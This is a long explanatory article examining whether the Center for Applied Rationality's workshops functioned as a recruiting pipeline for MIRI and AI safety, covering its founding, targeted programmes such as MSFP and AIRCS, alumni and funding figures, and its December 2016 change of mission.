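# Were CFAR's rationality workshops a recruiting pipeline for AI safety?

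## CFAR, MIRI and what the claim says

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that teaches reasoning techniques in residential workshops. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Andrew Critch and Michael "Valentine" Smith founded it in 2012. Galef came from science journalism. New York magazine's *58 minutes with Julia Galef* (2021) lists Salamon as a mathematician, Critch as a research scientist and Smith as a mathematics and science educator. CFAR's standard workshop, called the mainline workshop, lasts about four days and is open to people with no interest in artificial intelligence (AI). Critics say these workshops served mainly to move people and money toward AI safety (work to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm), and above all toward the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

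MIRI is also a Berkeley nonprofit. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, and it was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Its staff argue that self-improving AI smarter than people is an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Yudkowsky also started LessWrong, a community blog on rationality. According to RationalWiki's article *LessWrong*, many of its members share his interest in AI. CFAR grew out of the blog's readership, and the organisers of the earliest camps asked applicants to have read fifteen or twenty of its core posts.

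### Origins inside MIRI

The journalist Jennifer Kahn attended a workshop in the summer of 2015 and described CFAR's origins in "The Happiness Code", published in the New York Times Magazine in January 2016. Yudkowsky had found over the years that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to look for a solution. She told Kahn that there is little data to extrapolate from for such risks, which makes them hard to assess and discourages researchers from studying them at all. CFAR's original mandate, according to Kahn, was to give researchers mental tools for overcoming their unconscious assumptions.

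Salamon's later account fits this. In *Comment reply*, a retrospective post on why CFAR made less progress than she had hoped, she described her working theory that people had trouble taking AI risk seriously because of gaps in their general reasoning. On this theory, anyone who wanted to persuade them should improve their reasoning rather than just get them to like the phrase "AI safety".

Much of the later dispute depends on whether that theory is right. If it is, teaching and recruiting are nearly the same activity, because a person who learns to reason well will become concerned about AI risk without being pressed. But if careful people can look at the arguments and still disagree, teaching and recruiting are different activities, and the teacher has to decide which students count as successes.

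The first trial was a free week in Berkeley from 28 May to 4 June 2011. Salamon (2011), in *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk*, offered room, board and tuition at MIRI's expense, and 112 people applied for just over 20 places. She planned sixteen three-hour sessions: eight on rationality (rough numerical estimates, Bayes' theorem in daily life), five on social skills such as body language and dress, and three on AI and other existential risks. Participants could also book individual meetings about careers or about joining risk research. Salamon herself asked in the announcement why MIRI was paying, and answered that it wanted to reduce existential risk and for that needed "more rational, effective people" who could do the research, fund it or exert influence in other ways.

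The organiser of the camp that CFAR's workshops grew out of openly described it as a recruiting event in the announcement. Readers argued about this in the comments. One of MIRI's donors asked how the graduates were supposed to reduce existential risk. Another reader answered that people who benefited from the camp would be far more likely to donate for the rest of their lives. Someone else was uncomfortable with that answer and suggested sticking to "the party line about raising the sanity waterline", which is LessWrong's phrase for improving how people in general think.

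MIRI's staff were soon preparing to move the training to a separate organisation. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, by Issa Rice and Vipul Naik, dates CFAR's articles of incorporation to 18 July 2011, under the name Feynman Foundation. The next month, in the online discussion of the *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), a staff member wrote that people inside generally agreed on spinning off the training. Readers gave reasons for having two organisations with different aims. One pointed out that donors expected their money to go to AI research, that most people who learned to reason better would never work on AI, and that an association with talk of a singularity would damage the reputation of careful reasoning. Another thought that rationality training could spread to every major city and would then take up most of MIRI's attention.

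MIRI's monthly reports from the following spring suggest otherwise. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012) announced CFAR's name and described SPARC, a planned rationality camp for mathematically gifted high-school students. It linked the camp both to the spin-off and to the search for "elite young math talent" for MIRI's research. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, May 2012* (2012) called the spin-off "in keeping with SI's strategic plan". SPARC was not the mainline workshop, and one line in a progress report is weak evidence about CFAR as a whole. Still, the people building CFAR evidently saw no conflict then between educating people and scouting them.

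The first camps to charge a fee came in the same months. In *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*, Salamon (2012) offered two three-day camps at $650 and one eight-day camp at $1,500. Existential risk no longer appeared in the title or the list of classes, and only an optional conversation about philanthropy or risk research remained.

One reader asked for a breakdown of costs to show that the camps were not a MIRI fundraiser. An organiser replied that lodging and meals came to about $115 per person per night, and that a three-day camp included four nights. That leaves $190 of the $650 fee, or less than $5,000 from a camp of two dozen people. Salamon said that preparing each camp took about five full-time staff more than a month. Most of them earned $3,000 a month, so wages alone came to about $15,000. The fees therefore cannot have financed MIRI. Kahn instead reports that MIRI provided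 CFAR's original funding.

CFAR and MIRI were formally separate by the end of 2012. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, referred to the "now-separate" CFAR and said it would hold its own fundraiser. He also wrote that twelve years of movement-building, including LessWrong, had been meant to create a community of supporters and a pool of potential researchers, and that MIRI would now turn to research.

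CFAR and MIRI continued to share people and office space. Salamon was still co-writing papers on AI risk in early 2012, according to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, February 2012* (2012), and Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser were both listed as instructors for that year's camps. In a comment under Galef's *New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)* (2013), Muehlhauser said he worked in the office where CFAR developed and tested its lessons. He had just attended a workshop, credited it with fixing his sleep, and expected to send nearly all of MIRI's staff to one. The two organisations still shared an office when Kahn wrote her article nearly three years later.

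### The mainline workshop

In that 2013 post, Galef advertised a four-day workshop at a retreat near San Francisco for $3,900, including food and lodging. Participants would spend three days in classes, six hours a day in groups of four to six, followed by a day of supervised practice that they could skip for a reduced price of $3,400. They also got six weeks of one-to-one follow-up and a place in an alumni network. CFAR offered scholarships, and a full refund to anyone who felt afterwards that the workshop had not been worth the price. Galef invited entrepreneurs, students, teachers, scientists, engineers and activists as well as LessWrong readers.

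Two years later, Kahn found 36 participants, six staff and six volunteers sleeping in one rented house in San Leandro, some on mattresses on the floor. Most participants were programmers in their twenties, and she met people from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. An instructor had interviewed each applicant, and a friend or relative had filled in a questionnaire to check the applicant's self-description. Classes ran in 80-minute blocks for nine hours a day, with more after dinner.

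The classes were close to self-help grounded in behavioural economics. In "goal factoring", a participant takes an aim such as a promotion, lists everything it is supposed to bring, looks for another way to get each item, and then imagines having all of them. If something still seems missing, the person has a motive they had not noticed. "Trigger-action planning" ties a new habit to a cue, for instance changing into gym clothes on walking through the front door. Another class taught ways to make a distant goal feel rewarding now. Smith led a session in which people did things that embarrassed them and watched what happened.

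None of the classes Kahn describes dealt with AI, but she found widespread concern about an AI catastrophe among the people there. When she asked why rationalists would be disproportionately worried about this, they tended to credit their openness to strange ideas. Many then acknowledged that the real reason was CFAR's connection to Yudkowsky. One participant told her that self-help was only the gateway and that the real goal was to save the world. This complicates any count of where participants later went, because some arrived already interested in AI, and four days in a house with like-minded people may have strengthened that interest whatever the classes covered.

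### What CFAR told the public

In public, CFAR's founders talked about reasoning in general. Gizmodo's *Why You're Probably Not as Rational as You Think You Are*, a 2012 interview with Galef, introduced CFAR as a think tank teaching techniques for effective decision-making. The summary of a talk she gave that year described training that would serve people's own interests "as autonomous beings in the modern world".

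Salamon (2013) gave the fullest statement of CFAR's aims in *Why CFAR?*, a fundraising post of 28 December 2013. She wrote that CFAR wanted in the long run to produce people able and willing to tackle the problems that matter most, "whatever the important problems turn out to be". It would do this by building a community with three properties: competence, epistemic rationality (forming accurate beliefs, especially where data are scarce) and "do-gooding", a desire to improve the world and the ambition to act on it. She reported that workshops brought in more than they cost and helped pay for basic operations. Donations would support free programmes, research, and courses with a much wider reach than the workshops. CFAR had already helped develop an undergraduate course at Berkeley with the Nobel laureate Saul Perlmutter.

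Under this position, which people later called cause-neutral, CFAR would teach people to reason and to pursue their own goals without favouring any particular problem for them to work on. It did favour altruism, which was one of the three properties. The formula left open which problem was important, but Salamon had been working on her own answer since 2008. CFAR kept to the formula until December 2016, when Salamon (2016) announced a change of mission in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*.

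Some readers of the fundraising post cared about both organisations. The largest gift reported in the comments, $40,000, came from someone who had earlier told MIRI's supporters about giving MIRI $130,000 in a single year. In this case a MIRI donor gave money to CFAR, which is the reverse of the flow that critics describe.

In Kahn's article, two founders describe the same workshop differently. Galef told Kahn that CFAR had designed its curriculum without consulting Yudkowsky and worked hard to stay "value neutral". Salamon acknowledged, in Kahn's words, that the aims were "ultimately proselytic". Salamon also recalled that the free test classes of early 2012 had gone badly. Hardly anyone wanted to think more accurately; people wanted help with email, eating and relationships. So the team realised it had to "disguise the epistemic rationality content" as advice on productivity or relationships.

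Salamon said that CFAR disguised training in forming accurate beliefs, which is different from disguising a pitch for MIRI. Critics could still make a lot of her choice of verb, and the remark does not clear CFAR, because she thought accurate beliefs would bring people to AI risk.

### Three questions in one claim

The full claim is that people from MIRI set up the workshops to recruit, that the workshops did bring in people and money, and that customers who came for help with their own lives did not know about the recruiting aim. Each part needs different evidence.

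Whether the workshops were created to recruit depends on the founders' purpose, and the evidence for that is what they wrote and planned at the time. There may be no single answer. Salamon came to the project from MIRI with a problem about AI. Galef told Kahn that she would not be devoting her life to the workshops if they offered only self-help, but the larger benefit she described was social progress through better thinking.

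Whether the workshops brought people and money to MIRI, or to AI safety more widely, is a question about their effect. A pipeline, or funnel, takes in many people and passes a few of them on to a particular kind of work. Finding MIRI employees who once attended a workshop is not enough to show that this happened. Some would have gone to MIRI anyway, since they were reading Yudkowsky before they applied, and others were already on MIRI's payroll when Muehlhauser sent them. Any count also has to separate the mainline workshop from targeted programmes such as the MIRI Summer Fellows Program and AI Risk for Computer Scientists, which CFAR and MIRI ran for people who might work on AI safety.

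Disclosure is about what participants knew when they paid. That depends on the wording of the announcements, what instructors told people once they arrived, and how staff chose among applicants.

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. The 2011 minicamp had a recruiting purpose and disclosed it in the announcement. A workshop with no such purpose could still feed MIRI by putting LessWrong readers in a house with MIRI's office-mates for four days, and one designed to recruit might recruit hardly anybody. Concealing a recruiting purpose would wrong the participants even if none of them ever changed career, whereas open recruiting could succeed on a large scale without wronging anyone. The money-back guarantee doesn't settle the question of disclosure, because it protected customers who found the techniques useless but did nothing for someone who liked the classes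 and never learned that an instructor hoped they would lead to work on AI.

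## How people and money moved from workshops to AI safety

If the mainline workshop was a recruiting pipeline for AI safety, a typical recruit would have applied, attended, kept in touch with other alumni, received an invitation to a targeted programme, and then taken a job or started research. CFAR and MIRI documented most of these steps. The evidence is weakest for the invitation, because CFAR's reviews of its alumni don't include the number of people who went from a mainline workshop to a targeted programme. Few of the people whose careers CFAR described went through every step.

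### From application to alumni network

CFAR's staff did some scouting at admission, when the instructors who interviewed applicants formed opinions about who might go on to do important work. The *2017 Impact Report* (CFAR, 2017) profiled 22 of CFAR's most influential alumni and found that staff had already thought most of them especially promising as incoming participants. A former staff member recalled in 2021 that between 2015 and 2018 CFAR "kept its eyes out" at regular programmes for people who might get involved with MIRI or similar work. They also said that most of CFAR's effort and curriculum in those years did not serve as a funnel into MIRI.

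CFAR surveyed its alumni in 2016 and 2017 to find people with an "increase in expected impact". These were people on a high-impact path that was substantially better than their old one, where CFAR had played a significant role in the change. CFAR staff judged who qualified, and counted 159 of 894 alumni. Of the 159, 29% said they had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7% of the other respondents. The 159 were also five times as likely as the others to have volunteered for CFAR or returned for an alumni workshop. CFAR noted that these differences don't show causation, since enthusiasts might do all of these things anyway.

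The people Stephanie Zolayvar met at CFAR events made her think of direct work as something she could do. In 2014 she was a software engineer at Google in Seattle and gave part of her salary to charity. She attended a workshop that September, trained as a mentor and volunteered at several more. In 2015 she left Google for the Bay Area, and she later joined Arbital, a discussion platform that grew out of an idea of Yudkowsky's. CFAR (2017) included her in *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk*, where she mentioned no targeted programme but guessed that without CFAR she would probably still have been in Seattle.

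### The programmes for future researchers

CFAR ran the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) from 7 to 26 July 2015. MIRI funded it, and participants attended for free. The organisers had the idea late, and when they announced it in April, they still needed at least 14 good participants to go ahead. One of them told a reader that it would have been harder a year earlier, when fewer mathematicians were interested in AI risk and a programme for MIRI was less compatible with CFAR's branding and broad appeal. So the organisers had thought about how working openly for MIRI would affect CFAR's image.

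The second run lasted 16 days in June 2016. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), the 14 attendees ranged from undergraduates to assistant professors and startup founders. They began with a four-day CFAR retreat, followed by a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda, three days of research together, and three days of forecasting practice, meetings with MIRI researchers and planning for collaboration. Room and board were free, as MIRI had promised in *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016). MIRI described the main purpose as developing problem-solving skills and mathematical intuition, but added that the previous year's programme had helped it identify people to hire.

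In 2017 and 2018 the organisers called MSFP the AI Summer Fellows Program. The announcement, *AI Summer Fellows Program*, gives the dates 27 June to 14 July but no year. The year must be 2018, because an organiser, colm, replied to a comment about the timing by looking ahead to "next year" and the 2019 edition of a large machine-learning conference. Participants learned CFAR's techniques and took crash courses in topics close to MIRI's research, such as logical uncertainty and decision theory. A MIRI staff member interviewed the finalists. *Summer MIRI Updates* (MIRI, 2018) reports more than 170 applications for 30 places, up from 50 for 20 places the year before. The fifth run, again called MSFP, took place from 9 to 24 August 2019 at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco.

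CFAR also held smaller targeted events, including a Workshop on AI Safety Strategy and a week for AI researchers from 30 August to 5 September 2016. A participant, aslanides, remembered the week as "immensely fun" in *Bay Area II*.

AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) was a bigger undertaking. *MIRI's 2018 Fundraiser* (MIRI, 2018) reports that the first workshop took place in February 2018 and that seven more followed that year. There were eight in 2019, and the last took place in early 2020. Each ran for four or five days, with roughly half the time spent on rationality and the rest on AI risk. The programme's web page, MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, says that the workshops were free, including flights from anywhere in the world. Participants came largely from communities such as functional programming, whose style of thinking the organisers considered well suited to the problem.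 They were a different group from the mainline workshop's customers, which suggests that AIRCS found many of its participants directly.

MIRI and CFAR were open with donors about the recruiting purpose of AIRCS. MIRI told its supporters in 2018 that it aimed these invitation-only workshops at "potential future hires". CFAR's progress report the next year, *CFAR* (2019), states that the workshops "are designed to recruit and train programmers" for technical research on AI safety, and that they took up about a third of CFAR's staff time. In October 2021 Salamon explained that MIRI had sponsored AIRCS to recruit for particular research programmes, paying the direct expenses and lending researchers to help run the workshops. She said AIRCS had not resumed mainly because MIRI had since discontinued those programmes, and less because of the pandemic.

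An AIRCS workshop was part of how MIRI assessed at least one applicant, the logician Arthur Milchior, who described the process in *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*. MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) linked to his account. MIRI's recruiter, Buck Shlegeris, paid him for a two-day programming project and invited him to the workshop. Half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris told him that MIRI would not take his application further. Shlegeris confirmed in the comments that the workshop had been the deciding factor. Salamon replied that AIRCS was "not entirely a MIRI recruiting program, although it is partly that", and that she hoped participants would go on to a range of careers in AI safety.

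### Who went to MIRI

The 2015 fellows programme gave MIRI one full-time and two part-time researchers. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) reports that, from the first year's eight AIRCS workshops, one person joined MIRI full-time, four became interns, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. Several others had gone to different AI safety organisations. The full-time recruit was one of three research staff MIRI hired that year. *MIRI's 2019 Fundraiser* (2019) states that MIRI typically drew its hires and job trials from AIRCS and had added eight research staff in two years. It does not say how many of the eight had attended an AIRCS workshop.

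The effect of the mainline workshop is harder to judge, and individual histories are better evidence of it than overall attendance. CFAR wrote in its case studies that most of MIRI's staff had attended one of its workshops, but some of them may already have worked at MIRI when Muehlhauser sent them. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* also lists a later workshop for MIRI's researchers, in November 2017.

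Benya Fallenstein had already collaborated with MIRI, which wanted to hire her, but she felt unable to leave her doctorate. After a workshop in July 2013, she used goal factoring in a conversation with a CFAR instructor, worked out what was bothering her, and planned a move to MIRI. Jessica Taylor was active in the Bay Area rationality community and expected to do machine-learning research at Google. She focused on her career at her workshop in January 2015 and joined MIRI that August. Patrick LaVictoire attended a workshop in 2012 and left academia for Silicon Valley, where he got to know the people around MIRI better. He then went to MIRI's own research workshops and joined in 2015. Scott Garrabrant had made progress on MIRI's problems as a graduate student before he attended the 2015 fellows programme. He then finished his doctorate in five months to start at MIRI sooner.

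All four had some connection to MIRI or its community before or soon after the workshop, so some might have ended up there anyway. Taylor put the chance that she would never have joined without CFAR at between 10% and 50%. LaVictoire thought CFAR had raised his likelihood of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%. Assuming CFAR never put him off, this means there was about a 50% chance that he would have joined without it. On these estimates, CFAR gave MIRI between 0.6 and 1 additional researcher out of Taylor and LaVictoire. Garrabrant thought that without CFAR he would most likely have come half a year later. These are guesses by people who liked CFAR, and LaVictoire warned that his might be badly calibrated, but they suggest a real effect that is smaller than a count of alumni at MIRI would imply.

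The impact report also suggests that CFAR was better at helping people already interested in AI safety commit to it than at winning over people new to the subject. Of the 22 alumni profiled, twelve worked directly on AI safety. All twelve knew about the subject before they came to CFAR, and for eight it was already a major focus.

The targeted programmes also scored higher per participant. CFAR rated each person's increase in impact on a scale from 0.1 to 10. Participants in AI-focused programmes scored 3.7 times as high as those at mainline workshops when CFAR credited each person's whole score to every event they had attended, and 2.9 times as high when it credited only the first event. Neither method separates the effect of the teaching from the choice of participants, and the AI-focused programmes selected people who were already likely to work on AI.

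### Two different shares

At the start of 2017 MIRI had six research fellows. Fallenstein, Taylor, LaVictoire and Garrabrant were all researchers there, and four people are two-thirds of a team that size. By June CFAR had 894 alumni, and these four were less than 0.5% of them. CFAR's broader count found 15 alumni (1.7%) who had worked at or collaborated with MIRI.

About half of the alumni did not fill in the survey, so the second share could be somewhat higher. If they had gone to MIRI at the same rate as those who answered, the share would be about 3.4%. That is probably too high, because CFAR's staff knew MIRI's people well and were unlikely to have missed an alum there who hadn't filled in the survey.

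The share is larger for AI safety in general. CFAR counted another 28 people who had taken concrete steps toward a technical career in the field, and 19 who had worked for other organisations concerned with AI or effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Together with the 15 at MIRI, these groups make up 7% of alumni, though some of the 19 had nothing to do with AI.

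The gap persists in later figures. CFAR's website gives a total of 1,317 workshop alumni, and MIRI expected a research team of 20 in early 2020. Even if all 20 had come through CFAR, they would have been only 1.5% of the alumni. It can therefore be true both that MIRI depended on CFAR for researchers, as a critic might say, and that hardly any CFAR customers went to MIRI, as a defender might say. The share of researchers who came through CFAR mattered a great deal to MIRI, whose executive director, Nate Soares, thought that losing any one researcher would have meant a smaller team. The share of alumni who went to MIRI is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to buy a workshop.

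### What a funder thought it was buying

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, awarded CFAR $1,035,000 over two years in July 2016. It was interested in the workshops mainly because they brought people into effective altruism or strengthened their ties to it. It called this "pipeline-building work" and thought CFAR was plausibly good at it, though it considered CFAR's management below the standard it normally expected. The pipeline it had in mind extended beyond MIRI, and one of its examples was the founder of Wave, a company that lowers the cost of sending money abroad.

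Another example was the 2015 fellows programme, which Open Philanthropy believed had succeeded in recruiting researchers for MIRI. After finishing a separate evaluation of MIRI, it substantially lowered its estimate of how much good that recruiting had done.

Its remaining example was the Future of Life Institute, founded in March 2014 to reduce existential risks. Four of the five founders were CFAR alumni. Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark attended the March 2013 workshop, and Victoria Krakovna attended one of the 2011 camps. Krakovna had not thought much about AI safety before the camp, but she began spending time with Boston rationalists she had met there, and through them met Tallinn and Tegmark. The institute's January 2015 conference led to a $10 million donation from Elon Musk for AI safety research, a much larger consequence than a few hires at MIRI.

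Tegmark called CFAR "instrumental in the birth" of the institute. But Tallinn and Tegmark had already worked together on a conference in 2011, and by 2013 they wanted to do more about existential risk. Krakovna guessed that without the rationality community the institute would probably not have taken the form it did, though some of the founders would most likely have started another project. CFAR contributed people and encouragement to an effort already partly under way.

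Nearly all of this evidence comes from CFAR, MIRI or an organisation that funded them. Open Philanthropy relied on conversations with CFAR and on Tegmark's comments, and CFAR's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's page before publication. CFAR published its case studies in January 2017, a month after announcing its focus on AI safety. It had donors who cared about AI, which gave it a reason to make the pipeline look more productive than it was. These sources are therefore more likely to exaggerate the flow of people than to conceal it.

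### Where the fees went

At the 2013 price of $3,900, a workshop of 32 people would have brought in $124,800 if everyone had paid in full, but not everyone did. The money left after food and lodging helped cover fixed costs, which *Why CFAR?* put at about $40,000 a month: $30,000 for wages, $7,000 for the office and $3,000 for everything else.

CFAR still relied on this income in 2016. *Metrics and Milestones*, part of its proposal to Open Philanthropy, said that without a grant CFAR would concentrate on expanding the workshops, and its executives would spend much of their time selling seats. The grant included $360,000 a year for organisational improvements, partly to free senior staff from sales, and $100,000 for workshop scholarships.

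By 2019, workshop fees had become a minor source of CFAR's income. In its financial overview for 2018 and 2019, CFAR reported income of about $1.5 million for the first eleven months of 2019, with 16% from workshops and 84% from grants. The workshop share was $240,000, less than two full workshops would have brought in at the 2013 price. By June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*, CFAR had received over $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy and over $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. About $1.2 million of Open Philanthropy's money was for summer programmes for gifted students, so it should not count as support for the adult workshops.

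Workshop fees funded CFAR, and none of these accounts records any of that money going to MIRI. The payments they do record went from MIRI to CFAR, for help with recruiting. At the end of 2019, CFAR expected about $215,000 from MIRI in reimbursements for AIRCS and MSFP.

Fees may have supported the recruiting indirectly. Salamon's description suggests that MIRI paid the direct costs of AIRCS but not the salaries of CFAR's staff. CFAR spent about $650,000 on salaries in 2018, and a third of staff time went to AIRCS, which puts the programme's share at roughly $217,000. If fees covered 16% of that, the same share as they made up of CFAR's income in 2019, customers contributed about $35,000 a year to a programme that recruited for MIRI. This is a rough estimate that combines figures from two years. Donors paid most of the cost. In an appeal to prospective donors at the end of 2017, Salamon said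 that CFAR's benefit grew almost in proportion to the number of free programmes it could run, because those could "target high-impact AI stuff".

Alumni could also donate to MIRI themselves. CFAR listed 32 people whose increased impact came mainly from donations, generally at least $5,000 or a plan to give 5% of their income, but it did not break the gifts down by recipient. Alexei Andreev attended a camp in 2011 and took a job at Google the next year so that he could donate, chiefly to MIRI. In other cases CFAR may have reduced donations to MIRI. Eric Rogstad and Ben Hoffman guessed that without CFAR and its community they would have kept ordinary well-paid jobs and given part of their income to MIRI and other causes. Instead, Rogstad co-founded Arbital and Hoffman joined a charity evaluator.

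## The December 2016 change of mission

By December 2016 CFAR had already run several programmes for future AI safety researchers, including two rounds of MSFP, but it still publicly described itself as cause-neutral, as it had in 2013. On 3 December, Salamon named AI safety as its cause in the LessWrong post *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*. She wrote that CFAR had been working toward a simple, clear mission, and compared the overhaul with the one MIRI went through under Muehlhauser.

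She wrote that CFAR cared a lot about AI safety in particular, and more generally about the odds that humanity "reaches the stars". She thought poor "collective epistemology" (how people reason together and decide what to believe) held such work back more than a shortage of people who endorsed it. CFAR would therefore try to improve both individual and shared thinking among the fairly small sets of people tackling existential risk. In a footnote she explained that "we believe" described how CFAR would plan and act as an organisation, and that individual staff members could believe something else.

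Salamon listed three groups CFAR would concentrate on: graduate students, researchers and project managers in AI who cared about AI safety and wanted to think better; people in effective altruism, including students, who were choosing careers; and "rationality geeks" who wanted to work out how good thinking happens, even on a subject as confusing as AI safety. She suspected that spending on these people would improve humanity's chances of survival the most per dollar.

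She did not say that any of them should end up at MIRI. When a reader later asked about people in policy, networking or management who would never do research at MIRI or at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, CFAR replied that it would love to help them train. The announcement is therefore much stronger evidence that CFAR was working for AI safety than that it was working for MIRI.

### Brier-boosting

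Salamon admitted that CFAR was somewhat tempted to persuade everyone else of its own favourite ideas about AI strategy, a practice people call "signal boosting", raising awareness or outreach. She wrote that CFAR forced itself not to do this because making AI safe is a research problem and "Nobody, today, has copyable opinions that will get us there." Instead, it would spread general thinking skills, an approach she called "Brier-boosting".

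The Brier score grades a forecast by squaring the difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 40% scores 0.36. Lower scores are better, so boosting a Brier score would mean making less accurate forecasts, as the commenter JonahSinick pointed out. Salamon told another reader that the name was just a pun. She meant that improving people's predictive accuracy was better than promoting almost any particular view.

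The promise covered only what instructors would teach, so CFAR could still serve AI safety through its choice of participants without arguing for it in class. The list of target groups shows that AI safety now openly guided that choice.

The plan also differed from the theory behind the 2011 camp, when Salamon wanted to improve people's reasoning so that they would take AI risk seriously. By December 2016 she was mostly addressing people who already did, and she thought they needed to reason better about what to do.

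Some readers doubted that thinking skill was what these people lacked. The_Jaded_One argued in a comment on the announcement that the search for new techniques was mostly finished. The commenter added that people get very little feedback on how well they think, and that they often gain more from sharing their group's opinions than from being right.

Salamon returned to the subject in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, posted on 12 December 2016. A reader asked whether someone who knew enough about AI to affect its safety was likely to be badly lacking in rationality. Another reader answered with a story that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells about himself. Kahneman was leading a team preparing teaching material on judgement and decision-making, and its members estimated that they would finish in about two years. One member recalled that about 40% of similar teams had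 never finished, and that none had taken less than seven years. The team carried on and took eight years.

The story shows that experts can reason badly about their own work. It is also awkward for CFAR, because Kahneman had helped discover the planning fallacy (the tendency to underestimate how long one's projects will take) and still fell for it. One commenter concluded that teachers of rationality must fail to improve anyone. Another thought this far too strong, since knowing about the fallacy could make people less prone to it without making them immune.

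### The note about general workshops

After talking to visitors at an open house, Salamon added a note to the announcement to reassure people who valued CFAR's other work. She began it with "Even though our aim is explicitly AI Safety" and wrote that CFAR still needed an art of rationality and a community to support it, and would invest in both. If funds allowed, CFAR would run some "explore" workshops to fill gaps in that art, and it would not design all of them around AI safety.

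The commenter orthonormal hoped that if CFAR was giving up workshops for the general educated public, someone else would take them on. Salamon replied that the workshops would continue, at least for now, with less direct focus but probably about as much development time as before. CFAR valued an independent rationality community in which varied people did varied things, and it still depended on workshop revenue for part of its budget.

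A reader commenting on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* found the original text more careful than the note added to it, because Salamon had not written in the original that AI safety was a new focus. The reader would have been much happier with a CFAR that promoted rationality for important questions and had AI safety as one of its projects, even if it did nearly the same things in the short term. Salamon agreed that framing mattered and deleted the note, which had been up for about a week. The reader also thought the title looked very much like "CFAR's new focus: AI Safety", and someone else replied that they had misread it that way until then.

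Deleting the frankest sentence from an announcement of CFAR's aims looks bad, but readers who saw only the edited post would have missed little besides the word "explicitly". The mission still began with AI safety, and Salamon pasted the whole note into her reply for anyone interested.

She replaced the note with links to two further documents, one of them a new mission statement on CFAR's website. This mattered for disclosure because customers were more likely to look at the website than to follow arguments on LessWrong. In the comments on *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)* (2016), the first readers found the statement hard to follow. One listed phrases that might put newcomers off, such as "original seeing" and "thinker/doer". Another pointed out that the second bullet point used "existential risk" and "AI safety" without explaining them, and was promised links. A third thought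 the page read more like "Anna's thoughts on CFAR's identity" than a mission statement. Customers could now find CFAR's aim on its website, though those new to the subject might not have understood it.

### What remained of cause neutrality

The other document was Salamon's post of 12 December. She wrote it because several people had told her that they too thought AI safety was incredibly important, and that CFAR should stay cause-neutral for that reason. They argued that neutrality would bring in people whom an open focus on AI might put off, which amounts to a case for neutrality as a recruiting device.

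Salamon did not take their advice. She separated the parts of cause neutrality that CFAR could keep from those it could not. CFAR would give students all the information they would want, even if staff thought some of it was misleading. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers they would want to meet, whatever those people's opinions, and let them develop their own values and arguments. More generally, it would treat students as they would want to be treated, given the beliefs and values they arrived with.

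One reader illustrated the first promise with the example of a libertarian asking a social democrat about government policy. The social democrat could share only the evidence for her own position, or everything relevant she knew, or everything that someone with the libertarian's preconceptions would find credible. The reader took Salamon to be promising the second or even the third. The answer was yes, or at least that CFAR would seriously try to do this.

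CFAR would not pretend that its staff had no views. It also would not emphasise every use of rationality equally or try equally hard to reach all kinds of people, because it was too small to do all of this well.

Salamon also said that CFAR should do nothing that would "work less well if the algorithm behind it were known". A workshop would break this rule if it recruited better when customers didn't know it was recruiting, or sold better because they thought it had nothing to do with AI.

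One customer, who had really enjoyed CFAR's May workshop, commented under the first announcement that they had gone partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be separate", given the shared staff and office. They firmly supported rationality training but were very sceptical of much of MIRI's work, and they worried that a link with AI safety would be socially embarrassing. They had already told CFAR all this in May.

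The comment is mixed evidence on how open CFAR was about its ties to MIRI. CFAR had not hidden them from this participant, who knew about them in some detail. Yet the appearance of separation had helped persuade the participant to buy, and they doubted that they were the only one.

In a footnote to the 12 December post, Salamon admitted that she had "goofed this up historically in several instances". The most notable concerned Smith and Galef, who had joined in 2012 intending to create a cause-neutral organisation. She wrote that most gaps in integrity come from poor planning rather than "strategic deviousness", and that hers mostly seemed to as well. She expected to do better with a simpler and clearer mission.

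Salamon was judging her own motives, so her explanation deserves less weight than the fact she conceded. Two of CFAR's four founders had wanted a different organisation from the one she was announcing. That counts against the idea that all the founders set CFAR up as a front for AI safety. It also means colleagues, as well as customers, could have been mistaken about where CFAR was heading.

### How far it was a change

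Salamon left this open in the first announcement and promised to discuss it later. But she wrote that CFAR had been thinking about AI safety, and "partly" planning backwards from it, since before the subject reached Newsweek and President Obama. She also wrote that CFAR had already been focusing on the groups she listed.

The record of CFAR's activities supports her account. According to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, the Future of Life Institute recommended CFAR for a $111,757 grant in July 2015 for a specialised workshop for "45 of the most promising AI students". Salamon had explained CFAR's mission in a question-and-answer post, *Why CFAR's Mission?*, on 2 January 2016, less than a year before CFAR revised it.

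CFAR kept running general workshops after the announcement, which changed its description of itself more than its schedule. The same timeline lists eight main workshops for 2017, compared with four in 2015, nine in 2014 and seven in 2013. Two of the eight were "Tier II" workshops, but the other six were still more than CFAR ran in 2015.

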